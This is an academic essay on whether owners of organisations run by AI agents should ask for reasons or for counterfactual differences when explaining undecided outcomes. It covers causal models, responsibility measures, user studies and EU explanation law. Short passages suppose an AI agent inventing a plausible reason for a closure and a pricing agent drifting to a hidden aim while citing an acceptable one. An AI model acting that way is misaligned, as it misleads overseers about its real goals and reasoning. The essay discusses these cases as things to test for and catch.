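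The assumption causes trouble when someone acts on the explanation. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows this with another loan. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the model approves the loan if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people save 30 per cent of their salary, so that $22,500 of the applicant's balance comes from salary and $2,500 from other sources. A salary of $85,000 would then raise the balance to $28,000, which is just enough for approval, so the applicant would need a rise of $10,000 rather than $25,000.

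This calculation follows Pearl's three-step procedure. We first infer the background facts from what we observe, here the $2,500 (abduction). We then set the variable we want to change (action) and solve the remaining equations again with the same background facts (prediction).

In a variant of the retailer's case, North's waste was already close to the limit. The fee rise reduced the region's orders by 15, so more food went unsold, waste passed the limit, and the forecasting agent cut the stock. South had more room under its limit, so the agent did not cut stock there. North still ends with 55 orders, but its stock equation is now Stock = Fee.

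| Change undone | North's orders, holding the other changes fixed | North's orders, letting effects follow |
|---|---|---|
| the fee rise | 70 | 85 |
| the stock cut | 70 | 70 |
| the merged routes | 70 | 70 |

The figure of 70 for the fee rise applies to an odd situation, in which the pricing agent left the fee alone but somebody made the forecasting agent cut the stock anyway. An owner who asks what would have happened without the fee rise probably wants the 85. Lewis's account also gives 85, because keeping the stock cut would take a second miracle. North stays open with either figure, but if the rule closed regions below 80, the two methods would give different answers about whether the fee rise made a difference to the closure.

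Holding the rest fixed is still useful for isolating the fee's direct effect, the 15 orders lost because the higher price itself drove customers away. The fee's total effect is 30 orders. If we let effects follow and add up the losses from each of the three changes, we get 60 orders, though North lost only 45. The sum is too high because the 15 orders lost through the stock cut count towards both the cut and the fee rise that prompted it. An owner therefore cannot divide the loss among the agents just by undoing their changes one at a time.

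Ignoring the effects of a change can also make a counterfactual look better than it is. Karimi and colleagues describe a farming team that learns that its rice paddy would yield more at a higher altitude. But moving the paddy uphill lowers the temperature by about 1°C for every 100 metres, so the yield may not improve. They prove that, in general, acting on a nearest counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if the variables acted on don't affect any others.

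The kind of intervention also matters. In Pearl's basic version, an intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, but Karimi and colleagues point out that many real actions only add to what those causes do. For instance, someone who borrows money from family still saves from their salary. If an owner has extra food sent to North while the forecasting agent keeps adjusting the stock, the owner has intervened in this weaker way, and the agent may cancel out the addition.

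Karimi and colleagues suggest calling nearest counterfactuals "contrastive" rather than "counterfactual" because they ignore causal structure. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, finds by contrast that most methods for answering "why not?" questions in AI are counterfactual and not contrastive, because they don't explicitly use the difference between fact and foil. The two complaints are compatible. A nearest counterfactual describes how the model's output causally depends on its input, but it may not describe how the world produces that input, and it may not answer the question someone asked.

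### Two kinds of contrastive question

Miller puts the difference condition into a structural causal model and distinguishes two kinds of question. A counterfactual question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is a hypothetical alternative in the same situation. A bi-factual question has the form "Why P but Q?", where P and Q both happened, in two different situations. The owner's "rather than stay open" question is therefore counterfactual, and the comparisons with South and with week 2 are bi-factual.

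The answer in each case is a pair of events, one for the fact and one for the alternative. Miller illustrates this with a program that identifies insects and spiders from their features. It labels an image a bee if the animal has six legs, a stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and four wings. A fly has the same legs and eyes but no stinger and two wings. The six legs are a cause of the label "bee", because with any other number the program would have given a different label. But they do not explain why the label was "bee" rather than "fly". The pairs that explain this are a stinger versus no stinger, and four wings versus two.

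For a counterfactual question, the first event in the pair must be at least part of a cause of the fact. The second must be part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. The two must not overlap, and the pair must be as large as these conditions permit. This definition supplies the counterfactual component that Lipton thought his own condition needed. For "Why did North close rather than stay open?", each of the three changes qualifies when paired with its absence. The threshold of 70 also qualifies when paired with a threshold of 55, if we treat the threshold as a variable.

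No setting of the retailer's variables leads to a review. The model has to allow the foil, so there is no pair to cite in answer to the owner's question about the missing review. Miller thinks the right reply in that case is to explain that the foil was not feasible.

Bi-factual questions can also compare two models. If the retailer updates its closure software and a region now closes with the same orders as before, the answer is a change in an equation, not in any region's data. Miller uses the same approach to explain why an outcome stayed the same after a model changed. He also separates causes from explanations, and says an explanation should supply what the questioner does not yet know. An owner who already knows about North's stock cut may need to hear only that South had none.

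Miller concedes that it is hard to argue that any one definition of a contrastive cause is correct, so he shows only that his has some widely accepted properties. His definition also depends on a definition of "cause". He uses Halpern's but notes that another could replace it. The choice makes little difference when there are but-for causes, but it matters more when there are too many causes for any one of them to be necessary.

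### Four changes where three would do

Suppose that in week 3 a fourth agent, which runs the retailer's marketing, also withdraws North's advertising. This costs another 15 orders, so North falls to 40 and closes. If we undo any one of the four changes, North has 55 orders and still closes, so none of them is a but-for cause any more. This is overdetermination, in which several factors are each enough for the outcome, so removing any one changes nothing. Here any three of the four changes were enough.

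Undoing any two of the four agents' changes would have left North with 70 orders and kept it open, so the agents seem to have contributed to the closure. Lowering the threshold to 40 would also have kept North open, so the rule is still a but-for cause.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, deal with this through the notion of an actual cause, a cause of one particular event. Roughly, a factor is an actual cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some contingency, meaning after certain changes to other variables. Take the fee rise. In the contingency that the marketing agent leaves the advertising alone, North has 55 orders with the fee rise and 70 without it, so the closure depends on the fee. Their definition has three conditions:

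- The factor and the outcome both occurred.
- Under the contingency, changing the factor prevents the outcome. If the factor keeps its actual value, the outcome still occurs, even if we restore other variables on the path from factor to outcome to their actual values.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous.

All four changes meet these conditions, and so does the rule.

The second condition needs its complicated second half to handle a different case, which Halpern retells. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so otherwise. Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause, yet we want to call it the cause and not Billy's. The same could happen at the retailer. Suppose North closes in week 3 at 55 orders, and the marketing agent withdraws the advertising only in week 4. Without the merged routes, North would have had 70 orders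 in week 3 but would have closed a week later. The merged routes caused the actual closure, and the advertising was withdrawn too late to cause it.

In his 2015 revision, Halpern allows only contingencies in which other variables keep the values they actually had. In the bottle case, we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. The bottle then survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. In the case of the four simultaneous changes, the fee rise is no longer a cause by itself, as it was under the original definition, because North closes anyway with the other three changes in place. Each of the six pairs of changes is a cause, and the fee rise is part of three of them. Halpern remarks that what we ordinarily call causes often turn out to be parts of causes under this definition.

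Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extend the original definition by giving each cause a degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters have to switch before any one of the winner's remaining votes becomes critical, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, it is 1 for each of the winner's voters. In North's case, one other change has to be undone before the closure depends on the fee rise, so the pricing agent's change gets 1/2, as do the other three agents' changes. The rule gets 1.

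These numbers depend on how many variables have to change, not on how much each one changes, so the rule gets 1 even though the threshold would have had to fall from 70 to 40. They also leave out intentions. Chockler and Halpern say their definitions are not about moral responsibility, which depends on intentions and on the alternatives that were open. Even if the manager of South had arranged for the waste limit to be lowered in order to close North, the stock cut would get the same number.

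They use a separate measure, the degree of blame, to account for what agents knew. It is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected its action to have. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose the pricing agent, before it raised the fee, gave a 20 per cent chance that exactly two of the other changes would follow and a 20 per cent chance that all three would, with North staying open otherwise. Its degree of blame is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.3.

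Some evidence suggests that people judge in a similar way. Miller's earlier survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reports experiments in which participants assigned responsibility to members of a group for a joint result in a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted their judgments better than either a simple counterfactual test or a measure of how far off each member's own count was.

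### Counterexamples

Halpern and Pearl first published their definition in 2001, and Pearl and Mark Hopkins soon found a problem with it. In Hopkins and Pearl's example, a prisoner will die if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C shoots him. A loads the gun, B does not fire, and C shoots the prisoner. The 2001 definition makes A's loading of the gun a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. A 2005 version avoids this by requiring that, with the gun loaded, the prisoner still die if we make only some of those changes. If we change only C's action, so that neither C nor B fires, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is not a cause.

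More counterexamples followed, and Halpern cites those of Hall, Hiddleston and Weslake. In one much-discussed case, a bodyguard puts an antidote in his employer's coffee, but nobody has poisoned it, and the employer survives. The antidote surely had nothing to do with the survival, yet it counts as a cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, and as part of a cause under Halpern's revision, because survival would have depended on it if someone had added poison.

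The case has the same equations as an ordinary case of overdetermination. The employer survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, and both are true. Similarly, a region might close if either of two changes happens, and both do. We want to count both changes as causes but not the antidote, and a definition that uses only the equations cannot separate the two cases. Two remedies are to add information about what is normal and to add variables to the model, but Halpern finds that these do not always seem satisfactory.

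Which definition of causation is right remains an open question. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, and recommends a rival definition after testing it mostly on Halpern and Pearl's own examples. The dispute has limited importance for a principal. Halpern proves that a but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition. Where none of the agents' actions was a but-for cause, the owner can still learn that North would have stayed open if any two of the four changes had not been made, which is true whichever definition is right. The choice of definition matters more if a contract or a law attaches consequences to the word "cause".

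The choice of model probably matters more to an owner. Halpern and Pearl stress that a claim about actual causes holds only relative to a model, and that two closely related models can disagree. Suppose someone describes the fee rise and the stock cut as a single "regional plan" that reduced North's orders by 30. Without the plan, North would have had 70, so the plan is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, although the fee rise and the stock cut each had 1/2 when modeled separately. If the model fixes the threshold inside an equation instead of making it a variable, the rule cannot be a cause.

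### What an explainer cannot combine

Even in a simple setting, no method can give counterfactuals with every property one might want. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) study explainers, which are procedures that take a classifier and a case and return counterfactuals. They state nine desirable properties and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. These results and a few simple implications between the properties rule out some combinations, and all the others are achievable.

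On one account, counterfactuals take two forms. A necessary reason is one or more features of the case without which the outcome would have been different. A sufficient reason is one or more features whose presence would have changed the outcome. These forms divide into five types, which differ in scope and in whether every case has a counterfactual of that type.

| Type | What it cites | Does every case have one? |
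|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | features that every case with this outcome has | no |
| Local necessary | features of this case such that any change to all of them changes its outcome | no |
| Global sufficient | values that, taken together, no case with this outcome has | yes |
| Sceptical sufficient | the same, using only values that this case lacks | no |
| Credulous sufficient | new values that change the outcome in this case | yes |

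One combination of requirements is impossible to meet: an explainer must always give an explanation, never give an empty one, and cite only features that all cases with the same outcome share. The retailer example shows why. With three agents, a region that starts at 100 orders closes only if all three changes happen, so the fee rise is common to every closure. With four agents, any three changes are enough, so no single change is common to every closure, and an explainer limited to shared features has no change to cite to the owner.

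It is also impossible for a method to always give an explanation, cite only features of the case itself, and guarantee that any change to those features alters the outcome. In Amgoud and Cooper's example, a program suggests an outing for a friend based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. For a friend who likes reading, on a freezing day, it suggests the cinema. It would suggest the mountains if the friend liked skiing, but still the cinema if the friend liked climbing. It would suggest the beach if the weather were hot, but still the cinema if it were mild. Changing both features does not always change the suggestion either, so this case has no necessary reason.

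Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons, where they exist, suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. Yet they find that nearly all existing explainers, including every method that looks for the nearest input, give credulous sufficient reasons. Their results concern classifiers with a finite number of features and do not cover causal models in which one variable affects another. The impossibility results probably carry over, since a causal model whose inputs do not affect one another works much like a classifier, but the paper does not show this.

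Credulous reasons are always available because they only have to hold for the case at hand, and they may not hold for any other. North would have stayed open without the fee rise and the stock cut, but a region that started with 85 orders and had the same four changes would have closed even without those two.

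## Whether principals should ask for reasons or for differences

The retailer's owner can find out what the closure of North depended on, although no one decided to close it. This does not yet show that the owner should ask about that instead of asking for a reason. The argument for doing so has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision-maker's reason explains an outcome only if someone chose the outcome for that reason.
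2. No one chose an undecided outcome.
3. A principal who asks for the reason behind an undecided outcome will therefore get a local reason, which explains something else, or an invented one.
4. A counterfactual explanation requires only that the outcome depended on something, and undecided outcomes do.
5. What a principal needs to know, in order to prevent, correct or contest an outcome, is what it depended on.
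6. So when an outcome is undecided, the principal should ask what would have had to differ, and should not ask for a reason.

Premise 5 is the weakest, and several objections to the argument are really objections to it.

### The premises one by one

Premise 1 is true only if "reason" means a motivating reason, a consideration on which someone acted. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh distinguishes three ways to explain an action. An intentional explanation cites motivating reasons. A causal explanation cites whatever brought the action about, which need not be a reason. In her example, Aruna fails to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill. A normative explanation cites considerations that count in favour of the action. A ruinous lease on North's depot would be a normative reason for closing the region, even if nobody acted on it.

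The premise is consistent with AI agents having reasons. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's outputs by the system's own practical reasons. If they are right, uncovered van costs are the pricing agent's reason for the fee rise in much the same sense that they could be a human manager's reason, but those costs are still not a reason for the closure.

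Premise 2 is true by definition, but an owner who has just read the closure notice does not know whether it applies. The manager of South may have had North's waste limit lowered to get the region closed, and an owner who never asks for reasons will not discover this. But differences can guide the search for reasons. Comparing North with South reveals the stock cut. The forecasting agent cut the stock because waste was over the limit, and waste was over the limit because the manager had asked for a lower one. A few questions of this kind identify the only person who wanted North closed, which the owner would not learn by asking each agent "Why did we close North?"

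Premise 3 leaves out an honest answer, that no one decided. Whether a principal gets that answer depends on who replies. Suppose the depot's lease was ruinously expensive. A manager who has to tell the board something, or a language model that has the firm's records and a question to answer, could easily reply that the firm closed North because of the lease. The owner looks up the lease, finds that the rent is as high as claimed, and believes the answer. The owner could catch the error by asking the counterfactual question of whether North would have closed with a cheap lease. It would have, because the closure rule counts orders and ignores rent. How often AI agents would invent a reason like this is an empirical question, and it probably depends a lot on how the owner words the request.

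Premise 4 needs only small qualifications. Some combination of changes would still alter an overdetermined outcome. If chance plays a part, as it can when an agent built on a language model responds differently to the same input, we may only be able to say what would *probably* have happened under different conditions.

Premise 5 seems right about correcting errors. Vredenburgh cites a pilot programme in Indiana that automated eligibility checks for welfare. Its denial notices gave "failure to cooperate" as the ground. Before the programme, people could have called a caseworker and found out which document or signature was missing. The notices gave something that looked like a reason, but people needed to know how their file differed from a complete one.

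Preventing a repeat takes more than knowing the differences. Undoing any one of the three changes would have kept North open, but it would also have led to losses on deliveries, spoiled food or half-empty vans, depending on the change. To choose between these options, the owner also needs the agents' local reasons for the changes, which are a disappointing answer according to premise 3.

### Reasons without a person behind them

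Someone could also object to premise 2 by arguing that the firm itself closed North for a reason. The vote on the pay rise showed how a body can reach a conclusion that each of its members rejects. List and Pettit went further in *Group Agency* (2011) and argued that some groups are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent has representations of how things are and goals for how things should be, and it acts when the two do not match. Even a simple robot that sets fallen cylinders upright can meet this standard. The retailer seems to meet it too, since it counts orders, has a rule about how many a region needs, and closes regions that fall short. On this view, the firm's reason for closing North was that North had fewer than 70 orders, even if no person or agent shares that reason.

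The owner can accept all of this. Described as "closing a region with fewer than 70 orders", the closure has a decision-maker's reason, and the argument for differences no longer applies to it. But the owner could have read this reason off the rule. It does not explain why North had only 55 orders, and the firm had no policy on how far the fee, the stock and the routes together should reduce them. Nor could anyone have argued with this reason. If a hospital had depended on North's deliveries, a board discussing the closure could have considered this, but the software would have closed the region anyway. When a body does deliberate, as the three employees would if they met and adopted the result of their vote, a principal should ask it for its reasons.

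Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described "programme explanations", which cite neither anyone's reason nor a particular event. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. The impact of a particular molecule broke the glass, but the water's temperature also explains the crack, because at that temperature some molecule was almost certain to strike hard enough. The temperature doesn't strike the glass, but it "programmes" for the crack, roughly as a computer program ensures a result that the electronics produce.

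The retailer's arrangement could explain the closure in the same way. Suppose that if the pricing agent had left the fee alone, the agent that sets delivery hours would have shortened North's hours to cover the van costs, which would also have lost 15 orders. North would still have closed. The arrangement made the closure nearly certain, whichever agent found the savings, as in the structural explanations Haslanger defends.

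An owner who undoes a single change may therefore achieve nothing. This is a good reason not to ask only about single acts, but it is less clearly a reason not to ask about differences, because a structure normally explains an outcome only if some other structure would have made the outcome less likely. Along with questions about the fee and the stock, the owner should ask counterfactual questions about structure, such as "What if an agent had been watching each region's total?"

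### Predicting new cases and noticing drift

Knowing an agent's aim helps a principal predict what the agent will do in new situations. The logistics agent minimizes the cost per delivery, so the owner can expect it to merge half-empty routes in any region. The counterfactual "North would have stayed open if the routes had not merged" does not support that prediction. The difference matters most to an owner who suspects drift, meaning the agent has begun to pursue something other than the goal it was given.

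Vredenburgh's account supports part of the objection. She argues that people who want to plan need to know the relevant rules and the causal generalizations that hold across a population, rather than the causal history of one decision. She distinguishes her proposal from that of Wachter and colleagues, which links one model's inputs to its outputs. Similarly, an owner who wants to know whether a region called East is at risk needs the closure rule, East's orders and an estimate of the loss each agent's changes usually cause. A single counterfactual about North supplies very little of this.

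The owner also has to know whether an agent's stated aim is its real one, which is hard to find out without counterfactuals. Suppose the pricing agent should only cover van costs, but the owner suspects that it has started to charge as much as customers will bear. Either aim could have led to the fee rise in North, and the agent would cite van costs in both cases if it has learned that this is the acceptable answer. But the two aims would lead to different fees if van costs fell by a fifth. An agent that aims only to cover costs would lower the fee, while one that aims for as much revenue as possible would keep it the same. Philosophers use the same kind of test to decide whether Mary ate her asparagus for her health.

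So an owner who worries about drift needs to know the agent's reasons, and the argument for asking about differences is wrong if it implies otherwise. But the evidence for those reasons comes largely from how the agent behaves, or would behave, across many cases, and one counterfactual about one outcome provides little of that evidence.

### Whether dependence can justify anything

Principals also want to know whether an outcome was justified, and they cannot learn this from what the outcome depended on. North would have stayed open without the stock cut, but the cut could still have been either wise or foolish.

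Vredenburgh argues for a right to explanation on the grounds that people who cannot avoid an institution, such as a welfare office or a credit system, have a weighty interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to influence its rules, plan their lives around them, and get errors and unfairness corrected. Causal explanations are best for planning because they show people what to change. For the other two purposes, she thinks people normally need a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it.

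Vredenburgh's main example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, therefore had some idea of what had made the difference, but this did not tell him why employers considered the test relevant. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that most applicants without such a father would have done so, because non-experts often cannot see that a criterion is objectionable.

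Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that someone can understand exactly how a machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs and still not know whether it makes sense to rely on those inputs. They proposed also looking at how and why the developers built the model as they did.

These arguments refute premise 5 as it applies to contesting a *rule*. Knowing what an outcome depended on is enough to contest a wrong input, such as an income that a bank recorded incorrectly, but not to contest the bank's reliance on income. The arguments do not show that a principal should ask for a decision-maker's reason instead, because a motive does not justify an outcome either. The manager of South had a bad reason for closing North. Vredenburgh writes that explanations in terms of motivating reasons "are not usually required to enable accountability". Her example is an Australian algorithm for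 detecting welfare fraud, which assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly over the year and so sent mistaken debt notices to many people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicized the method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing in detail why they had received their own notice.

When no one decided an outcome, there is no decision to justify, but people did decide many of the things around it. The owner can ask whoever maintains the closure rule why 70 is the right threshold, and ask the board why North should stay closed now. Answering these questions requires normative reasons, and the differences help the owner see which rules and settings to ask about.

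*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one for algorithmic decisions. This would make little difference to an owner, whose claim to an explanation comes from the authority to direct the organization. But some principals need a justification they can pass on. A minister, for example, has to defend an agency's results to parliament and to the people affected. Telling them that the hospital would have got its licence if the last document had come two days earlier doesn't justify the 90-day rule.

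In *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that a person should often make the decision after receiving an automated system's recommendation, so that someone is responsible for it. They imagine Herbert, a human resources manager who rejects April's application because she is a Black woman. Others can rightly blame him. If a fully automated system ranks her last on the same grounds and excludes her, there may be nobody to blame, because no person excluded her. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. To be responsible for the decision, the person making it needs an explanation of the recommendation, and Baum and colleagues consider reasons especially suitable. They also expect someone who can be blamed to take more care.

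This proposal can guide the design of an organization, but it cannot supply a reason for an outcome that has already come about without one. It also matters which step the person has to approve. Someone approving the fee rise would have looked at van costs and might never have thought of the closure rule, whereas someone approving closures would have decided what to do about North, and the owner could then have asked for a reason. An organization run by AI agents will produce many more outcomes than people can approve, so its principals would have to choose which ones are important enough to need approval.

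### Which answer serves which purpose

Since an owner may want an explanation for several purposes, the choice between reasons and differences is not all or nothing.

| Purpose | What a decision-maker's reason offers | What a difference offers |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a repeat | what it would cost to undo an agent's change | which changes would have avoided the outcome |
| Predict new cases | how an agent is likely to act elsewhere | little, without the rule and a causal model |
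| Contest the outcome | whether someone acted on an improper ground | whether a wrong input or a missed step mattered |
| Blame someone | what the person was aiming at | whose acts mattered, but not who was at fault |
| Justify the outcome | a justification only if the reason was also a good one | no justification |

When no one decided an outcome, any reasons given can only be reasons for something else, such as the fee, the rule or the lack of a review. They can still help the principal predict or prevent such outcomes. To assign blame or judge justification, though, the principal has to ask about those other things, because no one had a reason for the outcome itself.

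The row on blame reflects earlier psychological research that Celar and Byrne (2023) describe in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*. People asked for the cause of a car crash tend to name a strong cause, such as a drunk driver. When they imagine how the crash could have been avoided, they tend to change a background condition, such as the victim's route home. Both answers can be true, but nobody would blame the victim for the route. Baum and colleagues likewise hold that a harm can depend on what someone did without that person being to blame, for example because they did not know what they were doing.

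Even if no one is at fault, people may still have something to answer for. Buddeberg, in *Shared responsibility for the use of AI*, draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's work on structural injustice to argue that people share a responsibility to examine how they develop and use AI, and whether this is just. At the retailer, the owner and the managers could then have a duty to look at how the agents' tasks interact. Having this duty would not mean that any of them was to blame for North.

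### What people learn from counterfactuals

Even a true and relevant counterfactual is of little use if the principal does not learn from it, and researchers have rarely checked whether users do. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation in AI, of which only 21 per cent included any test with users.

They ran such a test with 127 people, who saw a simulated app, SafeLimit, that predicted whether somebody was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used the person's weight, gender, units drunk, drinking time, and whether their stomach was full. In the first phase, participants guessed the app's prediction for 40 people and saw the correct answer after each guess. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another read a causal explanation,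 for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that John was over the limit. In the second phase, everyone judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

| | Counterfactual | Causal | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 43 | 43 |
| Correct answers, both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanations | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
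| Trust in the app | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

People gave significantly more correct answers with counterfactuals than with descriptions, but the gain was less than five percentage points. The difference between counterfactual and causal explanations was not significant. People were still clearly more satisfied with the counterfactuals than with the causal explanations, and trusted the app more. Warren and colleagues worry that an explanation can make people feel better about a system without helping them understand it. They also describe an earlier study of an insulin-dosing app, in which people who received contrastive explanations reported understanding the system better, but their predictions were no better than a control group's. These people also tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong.

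The kind of feature a counterfactual mentions also seems to matter. Participants did better on gender and stomach fullness, which have two possible values, than on weight, drinking time and units, and with practice they improved only on the two-valued features. If this carries over to organizations, an owner may learn more from "the region had no review step" than from "orders were 15 too low", although nobody has tested that.

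Celar and Byrne followed up with four experiments using the alcohol app and an invented one, ChemSafe, which classified chemicals as safe or unsafe to handle. The two apps used the same logic and numbers, so they differed only in whether people knew the subject. Participants rated the explanations of 16 verdicts, then judged 16 new cases without help.

- **Predicting the app (177 people).** Participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but both groups predicted the app's verdicts equally well. Accuracy was 66 per cent for alcohol and 56 per cent for chemicals, where guessing would give 50.
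- **Deciding for oneself (173 people).** Participants had to imagine that the data described their own situation and choose whether to drive or to handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app significantly more often. They rated the counterfactuals only slightly more helpful, and that difference was not quite significant.
- **A wrong app (184 and 186 people).** The researchers reversed every verdict and explanation, and repeated both tasks. The form of explanation made no significant difference to how helpful people found it or to how well their answers matched the app's.

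The second result is the most encouraging for principals, who have to decide what to do, not just guess what an agent will do. But counterfactuals helped with cases that had a good outcome, such as being under the limit, while causal explanations helped more when the outcome was bad. Celar and Byrne suggest that people learn most from an explanation that explicitly mentions the bad outcome. A counterfactual does this when things went well ("he would have been over the limit"), and a causal explanation does it when they went badly. The owner of the retailer is asking about a bad outcome, so on this evidence a causal explanation might be more useful. However, the pattern comes from a breakdown of only 16 cases, and counterfactuals did not do better on all of them.

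In the experiments with the wrong app, people found the reversed explanations less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, presumably because they could tell that drinking more does not bring someone under the limit. They had no such knowledge about chemicals. Among principals, an owner who knows groceries would probably notice a counterfactual that made no sense, but a minister who oversees an unfamiliar technical agency might not.

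These experiments cannot settle whether reasons or differences serve principals better, because none of them gave anyone a decision-maker's reason and the apps applied a fixed formula to one case at a time. They do show that a principal's satisfaction with an explanation is weak evidence that it has taught them anything. A better check would be for the owner to predict which region will close next and compare the prediction with what happens.

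### What European law requires

Courts and legislators have had to decide what explanation people can demand when a machine produces an outcome that affects them. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The company invoked trade secrecy when the Austrian data protection authority ordered it to explain the assessment. The information it did disclose suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court asked what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, required the company to tell her.

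The judges held in February 2025 that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. They added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The ruling therefore permits a counterfactual explanation in a case like hers, but it does not oblige companies to give one or establish that one is always enough.

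The purpose the Court gave for the right goes beyond dependence. People must be able to state their view and contest the decision, which requires understanding "the reasons which led to that decision". Because the process was automated, these reasons cannot be anyone's motives, and the Court treats them as the procedure and principles that produced the result. The judges also held that if the Austrian court finds that the actual assessment differed from the favourable one CK had received, the right covers an explanation of why. This explanation is contrastive, with the favourable result as the foil. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

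The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), part of the AI Act, creates a separate right. It covers most of the high-risk AI systems that the Act lists. It applies when "a decision which is taken by the deployer", the organization using the system, is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person subject to it considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements".

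An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc asks what Article 86 adds if the GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation. The two rights overlap only partly. The GDPR right at issue in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right.

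Article 86 thus presupposes a decision taken by the deployer, which could leave a gap for undecided outcomes. For example, at a benefits agency, one AI agent might postpone a family's appointment, another might mark their file as incomplete, and software might stop their payments after 90 days. The agency might argue that it never took a decision based on any system's output. A court would probably not accept this, since the payments stopped in the agency's name. The GDPR already uses "decision" broadly, and one of its own examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In that sense, an organization can take a decision that nobody in it chose. It is uncertain whether courts will read Article 86 the same way. If they do, the "main elements" of such a decision could only be the 90-day rule and the events that triggered it, so the family would receive an account of differences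 rather than reasons.

Both rights protect the people an outcome affects, not principals, so an owner has to rely on the power to direct the organization. But a minister in charge of the benefits agency would need the same information to meet the agency's obligations. In its position paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organization BEUC complains that people cannot see why a decision was taken or whether it was fair. The agency could answer the first complaint by telling the family that an earlier appointment would have kept their payments going. Somebody would have to defend the 90-day rule to answer the second.

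## Why one outcome has many true counterfactuals

The family's benefit payments would have continued if the appointment had been earlier, the file had been complete, or the limit had been longer than 90 days. Counterfactual multiplicity means that one outcome has many different true counterfactual explanations. It matters to a principal because each explanation suggests a different repair, and the principal will probably hear only one.

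At the retailer, any one of four changes would have kept North open: undoing the fee rise, undoing the stock cut, undoing the merging of routes, or lowering the threshold to 55. Making or not making each change gives 16 combinations, and North closes only in the one where no change is made. The other 15 all give true counterfactuals, though 11 of them include more changes than needed.

### Where the alternatives come from

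Counterfactuals can differ in how much they alter a factor as well as in which factor they alter. North would also have had 70 orders if each of the three changes had been a third milder and had reduced orders by 10 instead of 15. Whether this is a smaller departure from what happened than undoing the fee rise depends on how one measures distance. Adding up the differences in orders gives 15 for undoing the fee rise and 15 for the three milder changes (5 + 5 + 5). Squaring the differences before adding them gives 225 for undoing the fee rise and 75 for the milder changes.

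The explainer also has to choose a level of explanation. At the level of agents, North would have stayed open if the pricing agent had left the fee alone. At the level of budgets, it would have stayed open if the firm had set money aside for North's van costs, because the pricing agent would then have had no reason to raise the fee. Counterfactuals about the threshold are at the level of rules. The agent and budget counterfactuals are both true, since the budget affects the outcome through the fee. An explainer who lists both will therefore have more counterfactuals than one who lists only what agents did.

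Leaving a level out can hide a difference that matters. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) examined examples in which the Halpern-Pearl definition seems to give unreasonable answers. For each, he could tell two stories that fit the same description but prompt different judgments about the cause, and he separated them by adding variables to the model. Similarly, "the pricing agent raised the fee" fits both a story in which the budget left it no choice and one in which it had money to spare. A model without a variable for the budget does not distinguish the two.

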